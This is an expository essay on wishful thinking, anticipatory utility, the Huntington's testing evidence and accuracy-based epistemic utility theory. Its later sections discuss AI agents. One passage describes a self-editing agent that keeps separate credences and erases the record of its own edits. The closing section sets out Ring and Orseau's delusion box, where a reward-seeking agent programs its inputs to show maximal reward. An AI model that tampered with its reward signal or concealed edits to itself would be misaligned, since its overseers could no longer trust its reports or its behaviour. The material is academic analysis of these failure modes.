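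One explanation is *anticipatory utility*, the pleasure or distress that people feel now because they expect something later. These feelings count even if the outcome turns out differently. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory to include them and showed that they can make a person's preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose an investor who will find out in a year what her savings are worth picks bonds over shares to spare herself the worry. On the last day, only a few hours of worry remain, so she may wish she could swap the bonds for shares, although she has learned nothing new.

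### Patients who judge the evidence correctly

In Kőszegi's model, a patient can learn her diagnosis for free and then choose a treatment. Let s be the health she will have with the right treatment, and l(s, t) the health she loses if treatment t doesn't suit her condition. Her utility today is u(expected health), where the expectation depends on what she knows. She will refuse the diagnosis if

u(E[s]) − E[u(s)] > u(E[s]) − u(E[s − l(s, t*)])

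where E stands for the average over possible diagnoses and t* is the best treatment to choose in ignorance. The left side is the cost of learning the truth, which is positive if u is concave. The right side is the benefit of better treatment. Joe faced the same trade-off over his modelling portfolio, and like him the patient draws the correct conclusion from whatever she learns.

The model implies that anxiety has no effect in some cases. If every possible illness is fully curable, no diagnosis is bad news, so the patient always wants to know. Anxiety also gives her no reason to neglect sunscreen, because she can put it on without learning anything about her health.

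She will almost never avoid minor news. Suppose a test could move her expected health up or down by e. Choosing a better treatment gains her 0.3e, and the anxiety takes away e². If e is 0.1, she gains 0.03 and loses 0.01, so she goes to the doctor. If e is 0.5, she gains 0.15 and loses 0.25, so she stays at home. Kőszegi cites a study in which women whose breast symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than those whose symptoms were stable or improving, although ordinary cost-benefit reasoning suggests that people should be keenest to go when the most is at stake.

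Kőszegi also shows that, under certain conditions, an anxious patient will see the best doctor or none at all, rather than choose a worse one to learn less. But a test could be vague about bad news only. Schweizer and Szech (2017), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, found that when patients both need information and dread it, the best test usually gives either a precise good result or a vague bad one.

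### How much optimism is best?

Kőszegi's patient can choose what she learns but not what she concludes from it. Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), suppose that beliefs themselves could be chosen and ask which ones would make a person's life go best.

The simplest version of their model has two periods. In the first, the agent chooses an action, such as how much to invest, and looks forward to the result. In the second, it gets the result. It always chooses the action that looks best according to its own credences, so it can't enjoy believing that it will be rich while saving as if it will be poor. The optimal credences are those that maximise

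W = ½ Ê[u(c)] + ½ E[u(c)]

where c is what the agent ends up consuming and u(c) is its utility. Ê is the average according to the agent's credences, and E is the average according to the true probabilities. The first term is the pleasure of anticipation and the second is the actual result. Optimism raises the first term but lowers the second, because it leads to a worse action. The agent can misjudge probabilities but can't believe in the impossible. Someone with a lottery ticket can overestimate its chances, but someone without a ticket can't expect to win.

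A shopkeeper might order her summer stock according to how confident she is of a good season. If her credence is too high by d, she gains 0.2d in pleasant anticipation and loses d² in unsold stock.

| Bias d | Gain in anticipation | Loss from bad decisions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | +0.0019 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.0025 | +0.0075 |
| 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.0100 | +0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.0400 | 0 |
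| 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.0900 | −0.0300 |

The net benefit, 0.2d − d², is highest where its slope, 0.2 − 2d, is zero, so the best bias is 0.1. Some optimism helps because the gain is *first-order*, meaning proportional to d, while the loss is *second-order*, meaning proportional to d², so the gain is larger when the bias is small enough. The loss is second-order because an accurate belief leads to the most profitable order, and profit barely changes near its peak.

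This argument works only if the agent has something to look forward to. If a risky investment has the same expected return as a safe one, a rational investor won't hold any of it, so the gain from a slight bias is only second-order, like the loss. Brunnermeier and Parker prove that some bias is still better than accurate beliefs in this case if there are more than two possible outcomes. They know of a special case with two equally likely outcomes in which accurate beliefs are best. Accurate beliefs are also best if anticipation doesn't count towards well-being.

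The optimism is about people's own prospects, so it can make them pessimistic about the world. In one example, identical investors trade an asset that has a 0.75 chance of doing well. At the market price, 78% of them overestimate that chance at 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22% underestimate it at 0.38 and bet against it. Both groups are equally well off.

None of these agents resists evidence in the usual sense. Each starts with comforting credences and updates them by Bayes' rule. Suppose Boris starts with a credence of 0.43 that his brother is alive, when the true chance is 1/3. A report of a survivor from the fishing fleet would raise his credence to 0.75, and the absence of one would lower it to 0.16. Boris expects his credence to average 0.43 after the update, as conservation of expected evidence requires, but an observer who knew the true chances would expect it to fall to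 about 0.40. Unbiased evidence therefore tends to reduce the bias, and Boris doesn't resist this. Comparing an agent's belief with the belief its model warrants doesn't reveal the bias, because the bias is part of the model.

### People at risk of Huntington's disease

In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) applied this model to Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder that usually appears in middle age. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and a blood test costing a few hundred dollars can show whether they have it. The study used data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined. Over ten years, only about 7% took it.

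Participants regularly estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. Clinicians also examined them for signs of the disease but did not tell them the results. As the risk implied by those signs rose from 50% to nearly 100%, participants' average estimate rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. Each extra percentage point of real risk added about 0.09 points to their estimates, where accurate updating would have added a full point. Among untested people with unmistakable signs of the disease, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

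People who were unsure whether they had the gene behaved in line with their optimism. They retired at about the same rate as people who knew they didn't have it, although the group at highest risk showed some sign of retiring earlier. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't.

Oster and colleagues explain the low rate of testing by assuming that people can choose a comforting belief only if they haven't been tested. Suppose that being healthy is worth 1 and being ill 0, that living by the wrong plan subtracts 0.5, and that anticipating an outcome is worth 0.4 times as much as the outcome. Someone at 50% risk who skips the test can believe she is healthy, which is worth 0.4 now. She will plan for a healthy life, so she can expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 later, for a total of 0.65. If she takes the test, she will plan correctly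 and can expect 0.5 later, but her anticipation will be worth only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on average, for a total of 0.7. The test is therefore worth just 0.05 to her, and a minor inconvenience could put her off. If anticipation didn't count, the test would be worth 0.25.

An agent that can distort its beliefs may avoid evidence to keep that option open, even if its utility function isn't concave. Boris, whose utility is linear, was indifferent about reading the coastguard's letter when he had only the letter. Suppose he also has the pill, but it won't work once he has read the letter. Reading the letter is worth 1/3 to him on average, while leaving it sealed and taking the pill is worth 1, so he now has a strong reason not to read it.

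The model also fits the finding that people with more signs of the disease were more likely to get tested, because people at higher risk have more to lose by planning for the wrong life. Money alone is a poor explanation for the low rate of testing, since only 20% of participants said it was an important reason for not being tested, while 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty. Kőszegi's model can explain why someone would refuse the test, but not the optimistic estimates, because his patient has accurate beliefs.

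The disease itself may cause some of the optimism. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages brain regions involved in recognising one's own disabilities. Patients underestimate their own impairments but can judge other people's accurately. In a study of people who knew they had the gene, half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. Klinowski and Paulsen also note that the people with the most obvious signs were the most likely to say they had no chance of having the gene. In the optimal expectations model, the share of people who say this should never rise with the risk.

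Oster and colleagues considered whether mental decline could explain their results, and replied that people with few signs also updated too little. But Klinowski and Paulsen cite evidence that awareness can start to fail before diagnosis. The estimates given by people with advanced signs are therefore weak evidence of wishful thinking. Brain damage is a less plausible explanation for refusing the test, since many who refused had no symptoms and some did not have the gene.

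### Shocks, losses and ambiguous patterns

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers can decide which belief is unpleasant. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments with 1,714 people in total. In the first, participants briefly saw a striped pattern and judged whether it tilted left or right. They knew that if it tilted in one of those directions, they had a one-in-three chance of getting an electric shock a few seconds later. Their answer didn't affect the shock, and they could win money for accuracy, so they had good reason to report what they saw. The researchers kept changing which direction was linked to the shock, so a general tendency to answer "left" could not explain the results.

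Participants identified 72.3% of the safe patterns correctly but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The gap appeared again in each of the later experiments, which used the threat of losing money.

| People | Task | Threat | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 221 | Tilt of one pattern | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 426 | Overall tilt of eight patterns | Loss of £1 | 4.3 |
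| 407 | Main colour of 100 dots | Loss of £1 | 8.5 |
| 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Loss of £0.50 | about 14 |

Another 300 people in the fifth experiment could gain £0.50 instead of losing it, with the same range of final payouts. Their bias went the other way, and they were about 5 points less accurate on the patterns that earned them money. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some were hedging, so that they might still win the prize for accuracy if they missed the gain. Whether or not they were, dread seems to distort beliefs more than hope does, which the optimal expectations model doesn't predict.

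The bias was larger when the evidence was more ambiguous. In the shock experiment, it was about 2.5 points for the easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. The bias was also larger for harder patterns in the next three experiments.

Paying people more to be accurate had much less effect on the bias. In the second experiment, the bias was 16.6 points when the prize for a correct answer was £0.10 and 17.0 points when it was £8. Participants did care about the money, since they took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder when the prize was larger. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made them more anxious but did not significantly increase the bias.

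A larger prize helped only when extra effort could produce better evidence. In the dots experiment, people had up to 40 seconds, which was long enough to count the dots. Among those who sometimes counted, the larger prize reduced the bias. Those who always counted showed no significant bias and were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never counted.

These results count against the idea that people weigh the comfort of a belief against the losses it could cause them. Engelmann and colleagues propose instead that people can deceive themselves easily, but only up to a limit set by the quality of the evidence. If so, the shopkeeper would be as optimistic as her sales records allowed, however much money she stood to lose.

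The shock experiment also directly tests conservation of expected evidence. Half of the patterns were dangerous, so even a Bayesian who looks harder for good news than for bad should have an average credence of 50% that the pattern they saw was dangerous. The participants' average was 48.6%. This difference is small but statistically significant, and it suggests that they distorted their conclusions as well as directing their attention.

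### Updating as a choice

Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, treat each update as a decision in its own right. Their agent picks the new credences that maximise

belief utility − λ × (distance from the old credences)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Belief utility combines how much the agent likes a belief with how well the belief explains the evidence, and α is the weight on the explanation. If λ, the weight on the distance, is close to 0, there is almost no penalty for changing a belief, and the agent believes whatever gives it the most utility. If λ is extremely large, the agent never changes its mind. If it has no favourite belief and both weights are 1, it follows Bayes' rule.

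For a yes-or-no question and an agent whose liking rises linearly with its credence, the solution is

new odds = old odds × (strength of evidence)^(α/λ) × e^(w/λ)

Here the odds are the credence in P divided by the credence in not-P, and the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is if P is true than if P is false. The number w is how much more the agent likes being certain of P than being certain of its opposite, and e is about 2.718. For Boris, with w = 1 and α = 1, the fleet's news would have these effects:

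| | Credence after no report | Credence after a report |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| λ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| λ = 4 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

With λ = 1 Boris is wishful. He takes full account of the evidence, then pushes his credence towards the belief he likes. With λ = 4 he is mostly stubborn and stays near his original credence of 1/3 whatever he hears. The formula therefore separates two kinds of resistance that can look alike from outside. A stubborn agent discounts both good and bad news, while a wishful one discounts only the bad.

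Hyland and Albarracin tested the model in simulations, where two agents with the same starting credences and evidence diverged if they wanted to believe opposite things. They have not yet fitted the model to data from people. It also covers only one update at a time. If Boris applied it repeatedly to worthless evidence with λ = 1, his credence would climb from 0.33 to 0.58, then 0.79, then 0.91. Something that the formula leaves out must limit real wishful thinking, and the experiments with patterns and dots suggest that clear evidence is one such limit.

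### Can anyone believe at will?

Any account in which people choose their beliefs faces an objection from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Deciding to Believe* (1973), he argued that nobody can simply decide to believe something, because believing it means taking it to be true. If Boris could make himself believe at will that his brother was alive, he would know that he could do so whether or not his brother was alive. He would have to treat the belief as his view of the facts while knowing that he had formed it regardless of them.

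Williams considered an indirect route, using an example much like Boris's. A man has strong evidence that his son has drowned, and asks a hypnotist to make him believe the boy is alive. This could work if the man forgot the visit. But Williams thought the man would have to keep getting rid of other evidence that contradicted his new belief, indefinitely.

The economists reply that people can influence their beliefs without deciding what to believe. Oster and colleagues say that someone may "choose" a belief by ignoring signs against it. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people remember good outcomes more easily than bad ones and so come to think good outcomes more likely. People may also start with a hopeful guess and check it only as carefully as the stakes seem to require. In each case, the person's belief seems to rest on evidence. In the model, the process is unconscious, and the agent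 doesn't know its beliefs may be biased.

Even on this reply, a comforting belief is fragile if the believer knows where it came from. But people may be partly aware of their own wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues found that people who described themselves as expecting the worst showed less of it, although the link was statistically clear only after the researchers excluded participants who had trouble with the instructions.

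### An agent that can inspect and edit itself

An agent that could read and rewrite its own workings would be in a different position from these people, but it would still face the basic trade-off. The trade-off requires only that the agent's utility depend on its beliefs and that the same beliefs guide its actions, not that it feel hope or dread. The agent wouldn't know the true probabilities in Brunnermeier and Parker's formula, but it could use its current credences instead to calculate the best bias.

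An agent that could edit itself might also escape the trade-off. The shopkeeper has to order stock according to the belief she enjoys, but such an agent might store one credence to enjoy and another to act on. The loss of d² would then disappear, and the best bias would be as large as possible. It is doubtful whether the credence it enjoys would still be a belief, since it would play no part in any decision. But if the agent's utility depended on that number, the agent would have a motive to raise it anyway.

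An agent that can inspect itself has a harder time keeping up a self-deception. If it finds a record that it once added 0.1 to a credence of 1/3, it can subtract the 0.1. Brunnermeier and Parker say in a footnote that an agent aware of how its prior was chosen might start to question it. They suggest that a model of such an agent should allow only priors whose errors the agent can't detect.

To keep the comforting belief, then, the agent would have to erase the record of the edit, and probably also its knowledge that it makes such edits. It could go much further than the people who misread ambiguous patterns, because it could also delete clear evidence. But it would still face the problem of Williams's grieving father. Evidence against its belief could come from any source, just as news of the drowned son could, and the agent would no longer remember why it should avoid that evidence.

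## An agent that values only the accuracy of its beliefs

Boris, Joe and the shopkeeper all prefer some beliefs to others, regardless of the facts. An agent could instead want its credences to match the facts, without caring what the facts are. It would want to be confident that Boris's brother is alive if he is alive, and that he is dead if he is dead. Its utility still depends on what it believes, but it seems to have no reason to avoid learning the truth.

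### Scoring a credence

Philosophers describe a preference for accurate beliefs with an *epistemic utility function*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) says this function takes a set of beliefs and a state of the world and returns the purely epistemic value of holding those beliefs in that state, ignoring any comfort or profit they bring. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend the view that accuracy is the fundamental epistemic value, so that credences are better the closer they are to the truth.

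The *Brier score* measures this closeness. A true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and the score is the square of the difference between that number and the credence, so lower is better. A credence of 0.7 scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the proposition is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow, and wonders whether some other credence q would be more accurate. She has only her present credence to judge by, so she expects q to cost

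0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

This is lowest when q is 0.7. Any other credence raises it by the square of that credence's distance from 0.7, so she expects to do best by keeping the credence she has.

The square in the Brier score is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, the forecaster would want to be certain of rain:

| Credence in rain | Expected Brier penalty | Expected plain distance |
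|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A score is *strictly proper* if any agent whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to score as more accurate than any alternative. The Brier score is strictly proper, but plain distance is not. An agent that minimised plain distance would round its credence of 0.7 up to 1. It would then expect a penalty of 0, and under Bayes' rule no evidence could lower its credence again. So an agent that cares only about accuracy can still become closed to evidence if it measures accuracy in the wrong way.

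### Planning to follow the evidence

Philosophers call updating by Bayes' rule *conditionalization*. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that under certain conditions it is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility. The most important condition is that the score be strictly proper.

The argument concerns plans that fix in advance what the agent will believe after each piece of evidence it might receive. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out a general version, due to Brown. The agent can choose its credences for each piece of evidence separately, because what it plans to believe after one doesn't affect its score after another. For evidence E, it should choose the credences with the best average score across the possibilities in which E occurs, weighted by its present credences. Those weights are proportional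 to its conditional credences given E. If the score is strictly proper, the conditional credences therefore have a better average score than any alternative, so the best plan is to adopt them after learning E, which is conditionalization.

If the score isn't strictly proper, the agent still works out its conditional credences, but then plans to adopt whichever credences have the highest expected score according to them. Suppose a journalist covering the search for Boris's brother wants only to be accurate. Her credence that the brother is alive starts at 1/3, and she is waiting to hear from the fishing fleet. A report from the fleet would warrant a credence of 2/3, and silence would warrant 1/9.

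| Plan | After a report | After no report | Expected Brier penalty | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the fleet | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| Conditionalize | 2/3 | 1/9 | 0.148 | 0.296 |
| Jump to certainty | 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

If she measures accuracy with the Brier score, she plans to conditionalize, but if she measures it by plain distance from the truth, she plans to overreact. She would then be unable to learn from a second fleet that arrived the next day.

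An agent that values only accuracy will also want to keep to her plan to conditionalize once the evidence is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* considers only the possibilities that the evidence leaves open, keeps the weights the agent gave them beforehand, and shows that conditionalizing still has the lowest expected penalty for inaccuracy. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) defends a similar argument, which its author had helped devise, later rejected, and then accepted again.

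The journalist therefore has no reason to resist the truth in any of the ways Boris might. Opening the coastguard's letter would cut her expected penalty from 0.222 to 0, while taking Boris's pill or reading his forged letter would raise it to 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1 = 0.667. Her expected penalty at credence p is p(1 − p), which makes her utility convex, so by the curvature rule she prefers evidence. Like the forager in Good's theorem, she welcomes free evidence, but she would want it even if she had no decision to make.

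An agent that cares about accuracy may still be slow to commit to a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also considers outright beliefs, which an agent either holds or doesn't. If a true belief has value R and a false one has value −W, believing a proposition is better than suspending judgment when the agent's credence exceeds W / (R + W). At credence 0.65, an agent with R = 2 and W = 3 will believe, because its threshold is 0.6. An agent with R = 1 and W = 2 will hold back, because its threshold is about 0.67. The second agent has the same credence as the first and has taken just as much account of the evidence, though it might look stubborn to an observer.

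### When a credence changes the facts

These results assume that the facts don't depend on what the agent believes. Konek and Levinstein trace this assumption to the statistician Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, and use an example to show what goes wrong when it doesn't hold. Whether you turn on the oven affects whether you eat. If you ignore that effect, you will conclude that you should never cook, because leaving the oven off saves gas whether you eat or go hungry.

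Some beliefs influence the facts they are about. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, describes a yoga student whose perfectly reliable teacher tells her that only self-doubt can stop her doing a handstand. The chance that she will succeed is exactly her credence that she will. Suppose her credence was 0.5 and, given what the teacher has said, her conditional credence is also 0.5. Conditionalization tells her to stay there. But with credence y, she can expect a penalty of

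y × (1 − y)² + (1 − y) × y² = y(1 − y)

This is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and 0 at a credence of 0 or 1. If she cares only about accuracy, she has a motive to make herself certain, even though the teacher has given her no evidence either way. Being certain of failure would suit her as well as being certain of success.

A belief can also make itself false. In a variant that Carr adapts from the philosopher Michael Caie, the student will succeed if and only if her credence in success is at most 0.5. If she has credence 0.5 in success and 0.5 in failure, she will succeed, and each credence will add 0.25 to her total inaccuracy. She can cut the total from 0.5 to 0.25 by keeping her credence in success at 0.5 and dropping her credence in failure to 0. Her credences would then add up to 0.5 instead of 1, which breaks the laws of probability. Caie concludes that it can be rational to break them.

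Besides the yoga case, Carr mentions this kind of dependence in beliefs about our own intentions and about how other people will respond to what we believe. An actor who expects to fail an audition can do better in it if the part calls for fear.

### The garden of imps

In the cases above, the agent's belief affects whether it is true. The philosopher Hilary Greaves devised a harder case in 2013, in which a belief about one thing affects many others. *Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson, 2019) quotes it at length. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps. A child is playing in front of her, in plain view. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read Emily's mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out to play in a minute.

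If Emily believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten hidden children has an even chance of coming out. She is exactly right about the visible child, but her best credence for each hidden child is 0.5, which carries a penalty of 0.25 whether or not that child comes out. Her total penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she could make herself certain that the visible child is not there, x would be 0 and all ten hidden children would be certain to come out. She could predict this with full confidence, so her only error would be about the visible child, for a total penalty of 1.

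Konek and Levinstein work out the options in between. If Emily has credence y in the visible child and matches her other credences to the chances, she can expect a penalty of

(1 − y)² + 10 × (1 − y/2) × (y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y²

The expected penalty rises as y goes from 0 to 1, so the more Emily trusts her eyes, the worse she can expect to score. An agent that cares only about its total accuracy on these eleven propositions will therefore reject what it sees. This result holds whenever there are more than four hidden children. With exactly four, the penalty is 1 for every value of y, so Emily has no reason to prefer one credence to another. With fewer than four, she should believe her eyes.

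This is the last of the four ways of resisting revision, because Emily has the evidence but refuses the conclusion. She may be unable to refuse it at will, for the reasons Williams gave, but she would gain from a pill that made her reject it.

Distinguishing the belief held from the belief warranted removed Boris's motive, but it doesn't remove Emily's. Suppose she cared about the accuracy of the credences that her present model would warrant just after she had taken the pill. Given the child she had seen and the pill's effect on the imps, the model would warrant credence 1 that each of the eleven children was there. All eleven would be there, so the penalty would be 0. If she believed her eyes, the penalty for the warranted credences would be 2.5. Her denial makes the garden more predictable, which makes the warranted credences more accurate too.

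The example doesn't need mind-reading either. Suppose a librarian will settle ten yes-or-no questions, on each of which an agent has credence 0.5, but only if the agent first takes a pill that makes it certain of one obvious falsehood. The agent's credences now affect only what it will learn, not the answers to the ten questions, but its total inaccuracy is still 2.5 without the pill and 1 with it.

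### Counting every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson reply that Greaves's calculation leaves out most of what Emily believes, because anyone with credences about eleven children also has credences about combinations of them. One example is the proposition that the visible child is there if and only if the first hidden child comes out. If Emily trusts her eyes, she gives this proposition credence 0.5, which is also its chance. If she denies that the visible child is there, she gives it credence 0, even though it is certain to be true. Denial makes her more accurate about some other combinations. For example, she would give credence 0.25 to the first two hidden children both coming out if she trusted her eyes, but if she denied the visible child, she would be certain that both would come out, and she would be right.

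They use a weather forecast to argue that such combinations should count. Ankita expects one storm during the week, with a 75% chance of it coming on Wednesday and a 25% chance on Thursday. Bojan gives rain no chance on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, Bojan's penalty is 1 and Ankita's is 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125, so Bojan appears more accurate, although only Ankita foresaw a storm.

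There are 2,048 complete descriptions of which of the eleven children are outside. Joyce and Weatherson prove that scoring an agent on these descriptions ranks its options in the same order as scoring it on every combination of them, and they extend the result to a wide class of strictly proper scores. If Emily trusts her eyes, she spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 descriptions that include the visible child, and her penalties add up to 1023/1024, or about 1. If she denies that the child is outside, she is certain of a false description, which adds a penalty of 1, and gives no credence to the true one, which adds another 1. Her total of 2 is the highest possible for credences that obey the laws of probability.

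But Emily can do something less drastic than deny the child outright. If she again has credence y in the visible child, matches her other credences to the chances, and treats the eleven propositions as independent, her expected penalty over the 2,048 descriptions is

1 + B¹⁰ × (4B − 3), where B = 1 − y + y²/2

| Credence in the visible child | Penalty on eleven propositions | Penalty on 2,048 descriptions |
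|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.000 |
| 0.25 | 1.66 | 1.011 |
| 0.4 | 1.96 | 0.994 |
| 0.75 | 2.41 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.999 |

The fuller score, which counts every proposition, is lowest when Emily's credence that the child is there is about 0.4. This improves on believing her eyes by only about 0.005, but an agent that cares only about accuracy will still choose it. Emily is then no longer certain that the child is absent, but she still thinks the child probably isn't there.

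Joyce and Weatherson suspect that agents will often be able to gain accuracy by adopting credences their evidence doesn't support, and they don't claim to have ruled out every such case. In their example, Ankita correctly has credence 0.9 in one proposition and 0.5 in another. If she raises the first to 0.91, the second will become certain. Assuming the two are independent, her expected penalty for inaccuracy over the four possible combinations of truth values would fall from 0.59 to about 0.18.

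The reply also depends on what the agent values. Joyce and Weatherson say that practical reasons might justify sacrificing accuracy about obscure combinations for accuracy about salient questions, but epistemic reasons never do. An agent whose utility function includes only eleven propositions will make that sacrifice anyway.

### Which way belief should fit

Konek and Levinstein accept the eleven-proposition score but dispute what it measures. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when he bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. Desires are like the list because the world should come to fit them, while beliefs are like the record because they should fit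 the world.

On this view, credences are good because they fit the world as it is, not because they change the world to fit them. Konek and Levinstein compare two ways of choosing a birthday present for your partner. You could find out what she wants, or you could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want them. The second way might produce a better match, but it is a bad way to choose a present.

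They therefore separate the *act* of adopting credences from the *state* of having them. The act is good if it leads to accuracy, so denying that the visible child is there is a good act for someone who wants only accuracy. The state is rational only if the agent, given her evidence, should not think another state more accurate. If Emily denies that the child is there, she should think that credences of 1 in all eleven propositions would fit the world better than her own, so her state is irrational. If she switched to those credences, they would lose their advantage, because the hidden children would notice and become less likely to come out.

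In giving this reply, Konek and Levinstein accept that rationality may require an agent like Emily to be less accurate than she could be, and that sometimes no credence is rational. For example, if Alice's boss will promote her if and only if her credence in being promoted is below 1/2, then whatever her credence is, she should think a different one more accurate. They blame this on the world rather than on their theory.

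Konek and Levinstein's verdict on Emily also needs an extra rule. If Emily is sure that there is no child in front of her and that ten others are coming, she is perfectly accurate by her own credences. To fault her, they require her to estimate accuracy from the chances she knows, even where her credences contradict them. This works if she still has the evidence of having seen the child. If she had taken a pill that also erased that memory, she could not tell that anything was wrong.

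### Does rational belief aim at accuracy?

Carr argues that epistemic utility theory has been using two rules under one name. A *consequentialist* rule scores credences by how accurate they would be if the agent adopted them, including any effect that adopting them has on the facts. A *nonconsequentialist* rule ignores such effects and scores credences by their accuracy in each possible state of the world, weighted by the agent's present credences. Greaves and Wallace's theorem uses the nonconsequentialist rule. The two rules give the same results when credences don't affect the facts, which is why few people had noticed the difference.

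The two rules give different results for the handstand. Under the nonconsequentialist rule, a credence of 1 in success has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and a credence of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25, so the student should stay at 0.5. But she knows that if she adopted a credence of 1, she would succeed and her penalty would be 0. Carr concludes that the expected penalty of 0.5 can't be the expected accuracy of anything the student might believe, because it is the score of a mathematical function, averaged partly over situations in which nobody has those credences.

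Separating acts from states doesn't settle this case. Carr raises this objection to Joyce's earlier version of the reply, and it also applies to Konek and Levinstein's. Once the student is certain she will succeed, there is nothing wrong with her state, because she will succeed. The only thing to criticise is her move from 0.5 to 1 without evidence. Konek and Levinstein's theory allows any credence in a case like this, so it can't explain why she should have stayed at 0.5.

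Carr thinks the evidence does permit 0.5. The student might have learned from experience that she tends to be unsure in such situations. What the teacher told her also favours neither success nor failure, and it would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between. Carr therefore keeps conditionalization and the nonconsequentialist rule, and gives up the idea that rational belief means pursuing accuracy. Accuracy can then no longer explain why anyone should conditionalize, and Carr offers no other explanation. The nonconsequentialist rule also permits some odd combinations of beliefs, such as being certain of a proposition and certain that you don't believe it.

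These philosophers disagree about what Emily ought to believe, but what an agent that wants accuracy will do is a different question. Konek and Levinstein point out that someone who cares only about accuracy can judge any action by it, including reading a sister's diary or building a particle collider. The same applies to taking a pill. Suppose an agent forms its beliefs by strict conditionalization but chooses its actions to make its future credences as accurate as possible. It will open the coastguard's letter and refuse Boris's pill. If it is scored on the eleven propositions in Greaves's garden, it will correctly conclude that there is a child on the grass, then look for a pill that makes it believe there isn't.

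## Agents rewarded for prediction or for knowledge that can fake their own inputs

The journalist who wants an accurate credence about Boris's brother has no use for a forged letter, because it wouldn't help her answer her question. An agent that instead cared about how well it forecasts what it observes next would have some control over which questions it faces. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what such an agent would do if it could fake its own observations, and compared it with an agent that wants to learn as much as possible.

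Both are variants of AIXI, an idealized agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more credence to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could carry out this calculation exactly.

### The delusion box

At each step, an agent of this kind takes an action and receives an observation. Its history, h, is the record of all its actions and observations so far. Each possible environment is a program that determines what the agent will observe after any series of actions, and the agent has a prior credence in each. ρ(h) is the total prior credence of the environments that fit the history. It starts at 1 and falls as observations rule environments out.

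The agent evaluates its options with two formulas:

v(ha) = the sum, over all observations o, of ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

v(h) = w × u(h) + the highest v(ha) available

The value of action a is the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The value of a history is its utility, u(h), multiplied by the weight w that the agent gives to that step, plus the value of the best action it can take next. The agent alternates between the two formulas to look ahead, then takes the action with the highest value. Ring and Orseau's agents differ only in their utilities and weights.

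The delusion box sits between the agent and an inner environment and can alter each observation before the agent receives it. Each action has two parts, a move in the inner environment and a program for the box. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged, and the agent has to discover that the box exists. Ring and Orseau use the box to represent any shortcut a real agent might use to control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

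### An agent that wants reward

In the simplest case, each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's utility is that reward. The agent therefore programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.

Ring and Orseau also calculate how confident it must be that the box exists before it is certain to try this. Let P(DB) be that credence, and r the average reward it would get by ignoring a box that does exist. Trying the box is worth at least P(DB) × 1. Ignoring it is worth at most P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)) × 1, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward. Trying the box is therefore better if

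P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r)

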